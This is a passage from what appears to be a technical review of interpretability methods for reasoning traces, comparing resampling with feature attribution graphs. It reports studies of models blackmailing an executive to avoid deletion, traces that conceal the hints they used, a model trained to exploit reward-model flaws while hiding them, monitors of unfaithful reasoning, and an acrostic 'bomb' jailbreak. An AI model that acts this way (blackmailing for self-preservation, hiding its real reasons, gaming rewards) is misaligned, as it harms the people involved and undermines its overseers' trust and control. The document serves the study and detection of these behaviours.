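Two further methods in *Thought Anchors* use attention. The first uses what Bogdan and colleagues call receiver heads, which concentrate their attention on a few earlier sentences, again mostly plans, doubts and checks. Switching off 512 of the model's 1,920 heads lowered accuracy from 64% to 28% when they were the strongest receiver heads, and to 37% when they were other heads from the same layers. The second method blocks all attention to one sentence and measures how the predictions for each later sentence change. The text stays fixed, so this measures direct effects. Results from both methods correlated only weakly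 with those from resampling, with average rank correlations of 0.22 for receiver heads and 0.20 for blocked attention. The correlation for blocked attention rose to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart, where less text can intervene. Some disagreement is expected because a method with fixed text can't capture changes in what the model writes next.

### When the model brings the idea back

A single replacement also shows little if the model restates the removed idea a few sentences later. Macar and colleagues encountered this in a scenario where the model plays an email assistant. The assistant learns that the company will delete it that afternoon and that the executive in charge is having an affair. They took 20 traces ending in blackmail from each of four reasoning models and sampled 100 rollouts per sentence.

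To remove an idea completely, researchers replace the sentence that expresses it and search the rest of the rollout for the sentence closest to the original. If that sentence is too similar, they resample from there and search again. The idea's resilience is the number of rounds it survives. They then recalculate importance using only rollouts in which the idea never comes back.

All types of sentence had about the same importance with single replacements, but sentences that planned the blackmail stood out once the idea was gone for good. Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after about one to four rounds and had an importance of 0.001 to 0.003. Starting from an even split between two outcomes, 0.002 corresponds to a shift of about three percentage points, which is too small for 100 rollouts to detect for a single sentence. Someone reading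 one trace might easily have concluded that the wish to survive caused the blackmail. Macar and colleagues call the self-preservation result a null finding and don't claim that self-preservation plays no role inside the models.

They also tested whether the source of a replacement sentence matters. They tried to deter the models from blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt, ethical concerns and the like. Handwritten sentences and sentences from other traces barely changed how often the models chose blackmail. Sentences the model itself produced at that point had much larger effects, and some types eliminated blackmail entirely. The immediate reaction differed less, as the model changed its plan after 67% of its own sentences and 62% to 65% of the others.

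A simple test is to edit "340" to "350" and let the model finish the sum. The result is hard to interpret because the model would almost never write 350 there. If it still answers 408, it may have corrected the mistake, which wouldn't show how it uses its own correct results.

### What resampling costs

At 25 tokens per sentence, a 5,000-token trace has 200 sentences and 19,900 sentence pairs (200 × 199 / 2). The feature graph for the same trace has about 62 billion possible edges, roughly three million times as many.

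The computing time goes into rollouts. A rollout from the start of the trace has about 5,000 tokens to write and one from the end has almost none, so the average is about 2,500. With 100 rollouts from each sentence, the total is

$$200 \times 100 \times 2{,}500 = 50 \text{ million tokens}$$

At the $2 per million tokens that Bigelow and colleagues paid for GPT-3.5, resampling one trace would cost $100. Each set of rollouts can be used to study two sentences, because rollouts that start after sentence 12, for example, contain sentence 12 and replace sentence 13. The comparisons between pairs need no extra rollouts.

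Resampling every sentence in a trace of $n$ tokens requires generating about 100 × (n/25) × (n/2), or $2n^2$, tokens. This total grows with the square of the trace's length, as does the number of edges in a feature graph. An 80,000-token output would require about 13 billion tokens. Resampling at every token would require far more. If two tokens per position passed the 5% threshold, generating 30 completions for each would take 750 million tokens for the 5,000-token trace.

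Even 100 rollouts leave a good deal of uncertainty. The standard error of an estimated proportion $p$ from $m$ rollouts is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}$$

which is 0.05 for $p = 0.5$ and $m = 100$. For the difference between two such proportions it is about 0.07, so an effect has to be around 14 percentage points to stand out clearly. If we test 200 sentences at that level, about ten will pass by chance.

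Filtering out replacements that are too similar in meaning to the original increases the standard error of the difference. It rises to 0.09 if half are removed and to 0.17 if only ten remain. Bogdan and colleagues warn that estimates from fewer than ten replacements are unreliable. Calculations lose the most replacements, because the model tends to repeat the same calculation. Reducing the standard error of each proportion from 0.05 to 0.01 would take 2,500 rollouts per sentence and 1.25 billion tokens.

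Studying a model's general habits can take fewer rollouts per sentence. Macar and colleagues studied how Qwen3-8B decides whether to interview a job applicant. They collected 500 traces for each combination of CV and name, but took only one new rollout from each sentence. They then grouped similar sentences and averaged the effects within each group. For example, calling the applicant overqualified made a "no" much more likely. When the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" appeared, the decision was negative 99% of the time, but the sentence had almost no effect because the earlier text had already determined the decision. This approach wouldn't help with a step that appears only once, because it relies on similar sentences recurring across many traces.

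### Predicting importance from activations

Several recent papers try to avoid most of the rollouts. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) examines the model's logits for the final answer after each step and finds that the answer often settles in a single step, well before the reasoning ends. Stopping there shortened traces by up to 55% with a negligible loss of performance. Finding text that no longer needs resampling this way takes little compute. But the method relies on what the model would answer at each point, so it may miss a sentence like number 13 in the base-16 problem, whose effect comes from the work it starts.

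The method in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* needs little compute for a different reason. It keeps the trace fixed, so the model doesn't have to generate new text, and the number of forward passes grows linearly with the number of units. It measures the fixed-text effect.

Another option is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a sentence's importance from the model's activations at that sentence. *Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?*, a paper at ICML 2026, reports that such probes can reliably identify important sentences using many orders of magnitude less compute than resampling. This is plausible in principle, because the total effect depends on what the model is likely to write next. That is determined by the text so far, which the activations already reflect.

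The paper also argues that if a probe can read importance from activations, importance must be a genuine property of the model's computation, but that conclusion needs further tests. Bogdan and colleagues could tell from activations what type of sentence the model was writing, and plans have higher importance on average than calculations, so a probe could do fairly well just by recognising plans. To rule this out, researchers would have to show that the probe can also tell important plans from unimportant ones.

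Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, report more detailed results for a different kind of importance. They count a step as important if the model can no longer reach the correct answer without it. They delete steps one at a time, prompt the model for its answer, and check that at least four out of five attempts are correct. They also require the shortened text to be something the model might plausibly have written.

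They chose which steps to delete first in three ways: by gradients from inside the model, by rankings from the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro, and at random. Deleting by gradient left the shortest sufficient text in nine of ten combinations of model and dataset, with 18% to 31% of the steps remaining. Gemini's rankings did worse than random in all ten.

Nikankin and colleagues then trained probes to tell important steps from removable ones. The probes were right at least 80% of the time on a balanced set, where guessing gives 50%. Gemini reached 60% at most, even with all the preceding text. The probes' accuracy fell by 10 to 20 points when they received the activations for a step without its context. The researchers left out the steps in the middle, which had some influence on the answer but weren't necessary to the model, and this made the task easier.

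More importantly, a step can be removable and still have a large total effect. If we delete the sentence in which the model decides to convert 66666 to decimal but keep the conversion itself, the model can probably still answer 19. The decision would then be unimportant by this definition, even though the rollouts shifted towards the right answer at that sentence. A probe trained on removability therefore can't replace resampling.

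*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) supports the idea that the text alone isn't enough to identify the important steps in a trace. It measures importance by resampling from each step and finds that steps with a clear effect are relatively rare. Models trained to find these steps from the text did reasonably well on incorrect responses but poorly on correct ones. In one geometry problem, two sentences in which the model questioned its own work looked equally important, but resampling showed that they weren't.

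The safest use for a probe is to decide where to resample. If a researcher uses it to pick 20 of the 200 sentences, they need at most 40 sets of 100 rollouts, or about 10 million tokens instead of 50 million. Those rollouts test the selected sentences but don't show which ones the probe missed, so some of the budget should go to sentences picked at random.

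## What do sentence-level units give up compared with feature-level circuits?

Sentence scores show which parts of a reasoning trace change the answer, but not how the model computed what it wrote or any computation that never reaches the text. Sentences are also harder than features to recognise on other prompts, and researchers can't adjust them inside the model. Feature graphs have overcome some of these limits on short prompts.

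| Question | Resampling sentences | Feature graph for one token |
|---|---|---|
| Would the model have answered differently without this step? | Yes, given enough rollouts | No, because the later text is fixed |
| How did the model compute a value it wrote? | No | Sometimes |
| Did something unwritten influence the answer? | Only if the researcher knows what to vary | Sometimes, if the features capture it |
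| Did the model use a step that it could have replaced? | Not from the score alone | Partly, because parallel paths are visible |
| Why did the model attend to one earlier step and not another? | No | Not without a separate analysis of attention |
| Does the same part recur on other prompts? | Only as similar sentences | Sometimes, as the same feature |

### How the model computed a step

Suppose resampling gives the line "36 + 59 = 95" a high importance score. The answer then depends on the sum, but the score would be the same whatever method the model used to add.

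Asking the model how it got its answer doesn't settle it either. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. But the graph for "95" had the parallel paths described earlier.

This loss is acceptable for many purposes. Someone checking a long argument mainly wants to know whether the sum is right and what depends on it. How the model computed the sum matters more for predicting which other sums it will get wrong.

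Sentence units also lose less information about what passes between steps than about what happens within them. One pass through the layers can do only a limited amount of computation, so a model working on a complex problem has to write down some of its goals and conclusions. Macar and colleagues use this argument to defend studying the text, though the model may still leave out something that matters.

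### Computation that never reaches the text

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku a problem that involved finding the cosine of 23,423 and multiplying it by 5. Haiku can't compute that cosine directly. The prompt added that the user had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Haiku's solution gave the cosine as 0.8 and multiplied it by 5, which leads to 4. This reads like an ordinary calculation. (In radians, the true cosine is about 0.755, so 0.8 could even pass for a rounded result.)

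The graph for the cosine value showed that the model had worked backwards from the user's hint. One path started at the 4 in the hint, and another at the 5 that the model was about to multiply by. They met in features that the researchers labelled "4 / 5 → 0.8". The model had divided the suggested answer by 5 to get a value that would give 4 when multiplied by 5.

To test this, the researchers suppressed each group of features in turn. Suppressing any group weakened the ones after it, and suppressing the "4", "5" or "divide by 5" features moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers varied the hint, the written solution consistently ended at the answer it suggested. On a problem Haiku could do, involving the square root of 0.64, it reached the correct answer regardless of the hint.

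Resampling the cosine line with the hint still in the prompt would probably produce 0.8 again most of the time, and rollouts with another value might still end at 4. The line would then get a low score, which is correct because the hint determines the answer whether or not the line is there. But a harmless restatement would also get a low score.

Researchers can learn more by varying the hint, which doesn't require features. If a hint of 3 led to 0.6 and a hint of 2 led to 0.4, they could infer the division from the text alone. They would have to suspect the hint first, whereas with a graph they could trace the answer back to the hint without suspecting it. But Lindsey and colleagues already had a clear guess about what they would find, so this case isn't evidence that graphs uncover such influences when nobody is looking for them.

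In another example with the same cosine, Haiku claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have. The graph showed no sign of a real calculation, though the researchers note that it could have missed one. Resampling might help detect such a guess, because a guessed value would probably vary more between rollouts than a computed one.

In their poetry example, Haiku had to continue a rhyming couplet after the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph for "rabbit" had features for "rabbit" and "habit" that were already active on the line break before the second line. This suggests that the model represented possible rhymes before it began the line, rather than looking for one only at the end. The "rabbit" features also appeared in the graph for "like", where they promoted a comparison that could end in that word.

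When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. They also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the line ended with the injected word 70% of the time. In the carrot poem, changing the features affected the last word only when the researchers did it at the line break. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied, either because the transcoder missed some or because the model doesn't always plan.

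Resampling the second line would show how often it ends in "rabbit" and how often in "habit", but not whether the model planned the word in advance, since a model that improvises well would also produce rhymes. A researcher could resample from every word in the line to find the point where one ending becomes almost certain, but the earlier words might have made that ending likely without any planning.

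Something similar may happen in reasoning traces. Scalena and colleagues describe research in which probes could decode a model's final answer from its activations before it appeared in the trace.

### Influences that the trace leaves out

In April 2025, Anthropic published a study of whether reasoning traces mention the hints that models use. Researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Traces that omitted the hint were longer on average, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

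The researchers also trained a model in settings that rewarded it for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. It learned to choose these answers over 99% of the time, but in most settings it mentioned the hint in under 2% of traces. Anthropic noted that the scenarios were contrived and the questions too easy to require written reasoning. On harder tasks, a model might have to write down more of what it relies on.

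More recent studies report higher rates. In *Lie to Me* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint in 95.5% of traces and 72.5% of answers. GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged it in 93% of traces but never in its answers. The gap between 39% and 95.5% for DeepSeek-R1 suggests that the rate depends heavily on which hints are used and what counts as an acknowledgement.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched for hint-related keywords in cases where the hint had influenced the answer. The keywords appeared in 87.8% of traces and 32.8% of answers. In about 12% of cases they appeared in neither, so a researcher would have no sentence about the hint to score.

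A trace can also mention a piece of information without recording that it decided the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues…* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models with prompts that contained information about a user's preferences, such as their political leaning. This information appeared either in the user's message or in the output of a tool, such as an email search. The researchers counted how often the answer followed the preference while the trace recorded no decision to do so. In all 15 models, this was more common when the information came from tool output, by 3 to 21 percentage points.

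Some of these answers may have matched the preference by chance, since each preference had two sides and answers followed the given side only 43% to 58% of the time. If models ignored tool output more often, more answers would match by chance with nothing to record, which could explain part of the difference.

Gema and colleagues also asked a monitor, GPT-5.6-Luna, to detect tailored answers. Given the question, the answer and the trace, it scored between 0.71 and 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The trace added only 0.01 to 0.02 when the preference was in the user's message, and nothing detectable when the preference came from a tool. A weaker monitor, GPT-4o-mini, gained slightly more from the trace, and in every condition.

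Researchers can still use sentences to study an influence that no sentence mentions, as long as they know what to vary. Macar and colleagues did this in the hint experiment described earlier. They also compared traces for job applications with names typical of Black women and of white men. The traces almost never mention ethnicity or gender as a reason, but the names changed how often certain kinds of sentence appeared. On average, this change accounted for 77.5% of the names' effect on the decision. That figure comes from a regression, not an intervention, and the result was statistically significant for only five of the eight CVs.

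Features could help when nobody knows what to vary. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in a reward model, which scores answers during training. The training also penalised the model for mentioning these flaws. A feature representing the flaws was active in all 100 test conversations, but in only one when the same texts lacked the conversation format. The model tended to add an unrequested verse about the task after a poem. Suppressing the feature and related ones reduced the probability of this verse from about 48% to 12%. The feature was much easier to find because the researchers already knew about the model's hidden goal of exploiting the flaws.

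### Written steps that don't change the answer

A trace can also contain steps that look important but have little effect on the answer. To find them, Scalena and colleagues cut each trace after every sentence, made the model answer immediately, and recorded its confidence $p_i$ in that answer. They define the commitment boundary $i^*$ as the sentence with the largest rise in confidence:

$$\Delta_i = p_i - p_{i-1}, \qquad i^* = \arg\max_i \Delta_i$$

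If confidence is 0.20 before the reasoning starts and 0.25, 0.90 and 0.92 after the first three sentences, the boundary is the second sentence, where confidence rises by 0.65.

The tests covered gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B on two sets of maths problems, a set of logic puzzles and a set of graduate-level science questions. For gpt-oss-20b on the MATH-500 problems, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Gemma often reached the boundary after 13% to 23% of the trace, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%.

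The researchers then raised or lowered some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces for a maths competition by up to 5. In one condition, they kept only the text up to the boundary and changed numbers in that text. In the other, they kept the whole trace and changed numbers only after the boundary.

| Numbers changed | Same answer, changes up to the boundary | Same answer, changes after it |
|---|---|---|
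| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

Scalena and colleagues call the steps after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning they accompany the answer without affecting it. That seems too strong. When half of the later numbers were wrong, the answer changed in 28% of runs, so the model was still using the later text.

The definition also affects which checks end up after the boundary. If a check finds a mistake and changes the answer, the largest rise in confidence will usually come during or after that check, so the checks left after the boundary are mostly ones that found nothing wrong. Those checks could still be useful. The researchers warn against treating the later steps as useless, since they measured only the answer the model gives when forced to stop.

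Their traces were also short. In the MATH-500 results, traces averaged about 300 tokens when the model went straight to its final answer and about 700 when it made other guesses along the way.

Sentence-level analysis gives up little here, because cutting the trace exposes steps that only look important in the text. But it doesn't show whether a line such as "Let me verify" involved a new calculation. Feature-level work on attention has begun to address this, as in the earlier example of 18 + 5 = 23.

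### Steps that the model can replace

A step can contribute to an answer and still get a low score if the model compensates when it is removed. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested how well nine open-weight models recover from changes to their traces in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* They started with correct traces for 600 maths problems, plus smaller sets of science and logic problems. They cut each trace at five points, altered it, and had the same model continue eight times.

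Two of the seven alterations added a wrong step or a false mathematical fact. Three inserted random characters, a Wikipedia paragraph or the start of an unrelated reasoning trace. The other two were meant to be harmless: a correct step from another model, and a paraphrase of everything written so far. The models still solved nearly all the problems in at least five of the eight continuations, though the smallest model did worse and early changes did more damage.

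In one example, the inserted paragraph was about slavery in the United States. The model identified it as unrelated to its problem about a two-digit number, then resumed solving the problem. Such expressions of doubt were common after a disruption and fell back to their usual level within about five sentences. The study used only problems that all the models had already solved, so recovery was probably easier than it would be on problems near the limit of their ability.

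A counterfactual importance score near zero can therefore mean either that the model didn't use the step, or that it used the step but found a substitute when the step was removed. The resilience measure that Macar and colleagues developed helps when the model repeats the missing idea, but a substitute may look different. If a model loses the line "17 × 4 = 68", it can still reach 408 by computing 17 × 25 = 425 and subtracting 17. A search for sentences similar to the missing one wouldn't find this.

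Inserting the Wikipedia paragraph also made QwQ-32B's traces 167% longer on average, not counting the inserted text. If removing a step leaves the answer unchanged but makes the trace much longer, the model probably had to redo some work.

Within a single token, feature graphs are better than sentence-level units at separating two paths to the same answer. When Haiku names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas, Lindsey and colleagues found one path from Dallas through Texas to Austin and another directly from Dallas to Austin. The graph shows how much each path contributed, even if either would have been enough. A graph for a final answer can't do the same for two methods written out in the reasoning trace, because the model might have used the second only if the first had been missing.

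### Where one unit ends and the next begins

A single sentence can do several things, but sentence-level analysis gives it only one score. For example, "Wait, 17 × 4 is 68, not 58, so I need to redo the sum" expresses doubt, corrects a number and states the next step.

The paraphrasing experiment by von Recum and colleagues shows that wording can matter apart from content. The paraphrases kept the meaning but removed much of the doubt. About 15% of sentences in unaltered traces expressed doubt, compared with 7% in the paraphrased text and 8% in the models' continuations. After paraphrasing, three models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output wrote traces about 60% shorter, while two other models wrote much longer ones. Paraphrasing also reduced accuracy more consistently than any other change, including adding false facts.

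A researcher could try to separate these effects by sorting the replacement sentences, for instance comparing those that only express doubt with those that also correct the number. But if 100 rollouts fall evenly into four groups, each has only 25, and the standard error for a proportion of 0.5 rises from 0.05 to 0.10.

Features can distinguish overlapping roles even within a few symbols. Lindsey and colleagues had Haiku complete a line of code that multiplies (4 + 5) by 3. In their graph, the features for "4 + 5" both promoted the output "9" and passed the 9 on to the multiplication, which gave the correct answer, 27.

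Scores also depend on where the researcher divides the text. Scalena and colleagues split traces at sentence-ending punctuation, while von Recum and colleagues split them at blank lines. In the earlier example, the probability of 408 was 0.34 before the model wrote that it would check 17 × 4 and 0.90 afterwards. Suppose it rises to 0.99 once the model writes 68. If we split the text into sentences, the plan to check accounts for a rise of 0.56 and the calculation for 0.09. If both are in one paragraph and we split at blank lines, we see only the combined rise of 0.65.

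Lindsey and colleagues found important information on line breaks, full stops and other punctuation in several of their examples, including the rhyming couplet, but sentence-level methods treat these tokens as boundaries between units. Choosing units is also a problem for feature graphs, because of feature splitting.

### Parts that recur and can be changed

Researchers can look for a feature in other texts and change it without editing the model's input. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features in the Dallas question with California features from a question about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

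The researchers also found that one feature from the 36 + 59 example was active far beyond arithmetic problems. It responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. In one academic reference, it was active where the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Nothing in the reference looks like a sum, so comparing sentences wouldn't have connected it with "36 + 59 = 95".

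Sentences recur to some extent. When Scalena and colleagues sampled several traces for the same problem, the sets of intermediate guesses had a median overlap of 0.71, where 1 means identical. Categories such as plans, calculations and doubts also apply across many problems. But two sentences in the same category may involve completely different computations. A researcher can also change a sentence only by editing the text, and the model may then correct the edit.

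Feature reuse also has limits. Lindsey and colleagues asked a model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the groups they identified as multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. To change the task from antonyms to synonyms, they had to set the synonym features to six times their normal activation, so the result may not reflect how the model usually works.

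### What feature circuits leave out too

The feature-level examples here are all short and come from the minority of prompts where the method gave useful insight. Even these examples left some of the main questions open. The cosine graph traced 0.8 back to the user's hint, but it couldn't explain why the model used the hint at all, because the method holds attention fixed.

In another example from Lindsey and colleagues, freezing attention led to the wrong prediction. Their prompt hid the word "bomb" in the initials of four other words and asked how to make one. Haiku worked out the word and began to comply, but started its next sentence with "However" and refused. In the graph, features for the start of a new sentence promoted "However". When the researchers switched these features off with attention frozen, the model mostly still refused, but without the "However". When they let attention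 change, it kept complying. The features seemed to matter for the refusal itself, mainly through a route the graph didn't include.

The graph also didn't explain why Haiku hadn't refused as soon as it wrote the word, because that depended on features that weren't active enough. The researchers guessed that the model hadn't yet connected the word with the request to make a bomb. They tested this by activating a "make a bomb" feature at that point, which could make the model refuse immediately. To find out whether it could still change course later, they looked at possible continuations of its sentences. At one point in the first sentence, about 30% of completions avoided giving specific instructions.

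## Can sentence-level and feature-level analysis be combined?

Researchers can use resampling to find the few sentences in a reasoning trace that change the answer, then build attribution graphs only for tokens in those sentences. This cuts the number of graphs from thousands to perhaps ten and gives a reason for choosing each target token. But the text before each target is just as long, and the graph still doesn't explain why the model attended to particular tokens and describes only one sampled trace.

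### From an important sentence to a target token

Suppose scores like those in *Thought Anchors* pick out five of the 200 sentences in a 5,000-token trace. Each sentence has about 25 tokens, but a graph explains only one token's prediction. To find the right token, a researcher can resample from the middle of the sentence, see which half contains the change, and repeat the process on that half. This takes about five rounds and, with 100 rollouts of 2,500 tokens each in every round, uses 1.25 million tokens per sentence. The search works only if a single token accounts for most of the change.

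The rollouts also help to define what the graph should explain. Let $z_k$ be the logit of candidate token $k$, $p_k$ its probability, and $v_k$ the share of rollouts that end in 408 after that token. The probability of 408 just before the choice is $V = \sum_k p_k v_k$, and a small increase in one logit changes it at the rate

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial z_k} = p_k\,(v_k - V)$$

Multiplying each logit by its rate and adding the results gives a single target, which software can trace the same way it traces the difference between two logits.

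In the earlier example, "So" has a probability of 0.4 and leads to 398, while "Wait" and "Hmm" have 0.3 each and both lead to 408. $V$ is 0.6, so the weights are −0.24 for "So" and 0.12 each for "Wait" and "Hmm". A graph for "Wait" alone would also include influences that favor "Wait" over "Hmm", even though the choice between them doesn't affect the answer. With the weighted target, those influences cancel out.

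Rollouts can then test the graph. In the 17 × 24 example, 408 had a probability of 0.34 before the model decided whether to check its work, and 0.10 if it didn't check. If a graph attributes the check to certain features, a researcher can suppress them only at that position and sample 100 rollouts. If the graph is right, the share ending in 408 should fall towards 0.10. A drop of 0.24 is about four times the standard error, so 100 rollouts with the features and 100 without are enough to detect it.

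### What remains difficult at the chosen step

If the decision comes at token 3,000, the full graph still has about 300,000 feature nodes and 22 billion possible edges. Resampling can also estimate which earlier sentences made the decision more likely. If ten sentences stand out, the researcher can trace only the features on their roughly 250 tokens, which reduces the graph to about 25,000 nodes and 156 million possible edges.

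This shortcut could drop the wrong sentences because resampling measures total effects, while the graph has to include the positions with direct effects on the target. The two kinds of effect agreed only weakly in *Thought Anchors*.

Frozen attention is still a problem too, so the researcher would need a separate analysis of attention for each chosen token.

The graph also covers only one sampled trace. To find out whether the same features usually trigger a check, a researcher could trace ten similar mistakes, some that the model flagged and some that it didn't. Reading the graphs would take about two days, at one to two hours each. These traces could also serve as the related prompts that ADAG needs to group neurons. Rollouts from a single point would be less useful for this because they share the same earlier text and therefore its activations.

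Resampling can also cause researchers to miss the most interesting step. The cosine that Haiku worked out backwards from a hint would probably get a low score, so researchers might never build the graph that exposed it. It makes sense to reserve some graphs for sentences that score low but look suspicious for other reasons.

### A graph for every step of a short solution

*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, by researchers at Meta and the University of Edinburgh, builds a graph for every step instead of selecting some, and trains a classifier to tell from the graph whether the step is correct. The method, CRV, uses Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which isn't a reasoning model. The researchers chose it because the searching and backtracking in reasoning models can obscure what happens in a single step.

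They trained a transcoder for each of the model's 32 layers, each with at most 128 active features per token. After the model has solved a problem, they split the solution into steps and build each graph from the prediction at a step's last token. The software traces backwards from up to ten candidate next tokens, keeps at most 4,096 features, and prunes the graph to retain 80% of the influence.

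With that limit, the graph has room for only one token's active features, which can number 128 × 32 = 4,096. It could keep 1% of the active features in a 100-token text and 0.02% in a 5,000-token trace.

The classifier doesn't get the features' labels or the text. Its inputs are statistics of three kinds:

- for the graph as a whole, the number of active and remaining features, the probability of the top token, and the entropy of the prediction
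- for the nodes, their activations and influence, the influence of error nodes, and the number of active features in each layer
- for the connections, their number, strength and density, how central the most connected nodes are, and the shortest path from the input to the output

The researchers tested CRV on true-or-false expressions, arithmetic with single-digit numbers, and GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. For the first two, they kept a step only if a larger language model and a program agreed on whether it was correct. The GSM8K labels came from the language model alone. Human annotators agreed with that model on 84% of about 700 steps from the first two tasks, and with each other on 87%.

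Each score below is the chance that a method ranks a random incorrect step as more suspicious than a random correct one, so guessing scores 50%.

| Task | Steps | Incorrect steps | Best baseline | CRV | Correct steps flagged when CRV catches 95% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false expressions | 126,624 | 0.2% | 58.8% | 75.9% | 79% |
| Arithmetic | 155,434 | 1.2% | 76.5% | 92.5% | 37% |
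| GSM8K | 8,737 | 6.6% | 62.6% | 70.2% | 80% |

CRV beat all ten baselines on every task, and its arithmetic result is strong, but it would flag too many correct steps to be useful for detecting errors. Among 10,000 arithmetic steps, about 120 would be wrong. To catch 114 of them, CRV would also flag about 3,660 correct steps, so only 3% of the flagged steps would be wrong. On GSM8K, about 8% of flagged steps would be wrong, barely above the 6.6% error rate across all steps.

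It is also unclear how much the graph contributes. Removing the node statistics lowered the arithmetic score from 92.5% to 88.3%, but removing the connection statistics lowered it only to 90.9%. This small drop doesn't prove that the edges are unnecessary, because the node statistics include influence, which the software calculates from the edges. The most informative baseline would have been a classifier that reads transcoder activations without building a graph, but the baselines didn't include one. The baselines that read the model's activations were weak. On two of the three tasks, the simplest of these probes worked best on the token embeddings, before the model had computed anything.

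By default, CRV builds its graph after the model has finished the step. When the graph was built at the end of the previous step instead, the arithmetic score fell to 86.0%, but the GSM8K score stayed at about 70%. So on word problems, CRV may be detecting signs of upcoming difficulty rather than the faulty calculation itself.

Classifiers trained on one task mostly did poorly on another:

| Training task | True-or-false expressions | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
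|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false expressions | 75.9% | 69.6% | 44.4% |
| Arithmetic | 61.6% | 92.5% | 57.0% |
| GSM8K | 45.8% | 55.1% | 70.2% |
| All three | 65.2% | 90.5% | 70.6% |

Two of the scores are below 50%, so the statistics that suggest an error in one task can suggest a correct step in another. Training on all three tasks worked better but requires labelled examples of each. A long reasoning trace may mix algebra, logic and recalled facts, so a classifier would need labelled examples of all three.

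### Correcting two errors

The researchers also used the graphs to correct mistakes. In one problem, the model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly added 5 and 9, but then multiplied too early, writing 7 × 14 = 98, and ended with 105. CRV flagged the multiplication step, whose graph contained a very active last-layer feature associated with multiplication. When the researchers set this feature to zero and let the model continue, it wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the correct answer, 147.

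In the other problem, −(5 + (4 × 9)), the model got 41 for the part in brackets but then subtracted it from −1 and answered −42. This time the researchers strengthened a multiplication feature, and the model multiplied 41 by −1 instead.

These interventions show that the features can change the next step. They are weaker evidence of what caused the mistake, especially in the first case. A last-layer feature can affect only the output logits, so setting it to zero is much like lowering the score of the word "Multiply". Replacing that word with "Add" would probably also have corrected the solution. Explaining why the multiplication feature was active too early is harder and requires tracing further back in the graph. The researchers present the two cases as a proof of concept and don't report how often such corrections work.

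The solutions are also very short. The expressions that people checked had about seven steps each, and the solution that ended in 105 is roughly 60 words long. The traces in *Thought Anchors* averaged 144 sentences.

Longer traces would also cause a labeling problem. The researchers discard everything after the first incorrect step, because it's unclear whether a step that calculates correctly from a wrong number counts as correct. Reasoning models often make a mistake and fix it later, so this rule would discard the corrections, which are the steps that matter most.

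### Tracing a few tokens in each sentence

*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (May 2026) comes closer to combining importance with tracing. Its method, CIE-Scorer, tries to detect written reasoning that doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. It selects tokens by the rule described earlier. For a candidate token with entropy $\tilde{H}$ and replacement effect $\tilde{N}$, both rescaled to between 0 and 1, the importance is

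$$I = \tilde{N}\,(1 + \beta \tilde{H})$$

where $\beta$ is usually 0.5. A token with a replacement effect of 0.8 and an entropy of 0.5 gets 0.8 × 1.25 = 1.0. A token with no replacement effect gets 0 however uncertain the model was.

The software then builds one graph per sentence, using the rightmost selected token as the target and only features on the selected tokens as sources. This keeps the graph small, but it removes every connection from earlier sentences. If the model writes "340 + 68 = 408", you can't use the graph to trace 340 back to the line where the model calculated it.

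CIE-Scorer adds links between sentences afterwards, but they don't come from tracing. A neural network first turns each sentence's graph into a vector $x_i$. The link from sentence $i$ to a later sentence $j$ is then

$$A_{ij} = \mathbb{1}[\,j = i+1\,] + \lambda \max\left(0, \cos(x_i, x_j)\right)$$

The first term is 1 for neighbouring sentences and 0 otherwise. With $\lambda = 0.5$, two neighbours with a cosine similarity of 0.6 have a link strength of 1.3, and two distant sentences with a similarity of 0.4 have a link strength of 0.2. So a strong link shows that the sentences are adjacent or have similar graphs, but not that one influenced the other.

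The method builds a second network of sentences in the same way, using the model's average activations on each sentence at layer 15. It then looks for the matching between the two networks that minimises the differences in their vectors and links. If the remaining distance is large, it classifies the reasoning as unfaithful.

The researchers tested this on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's solutions to questions on logic, common misconceptions, algebra and biology. The table shows the share of solutions each method correctly classified as faithful or unfaithful.

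| Dataset | CIE-Scorer | Best other method | CRV |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogicQA | 69.0% | 57.5% | Out of memory |
| TruthfulQA | 78.0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| AQuA | 77.0% | 73.7% | 63.0% |
| HLE-Bio | 78.0% | 70.2% | Out of memory |

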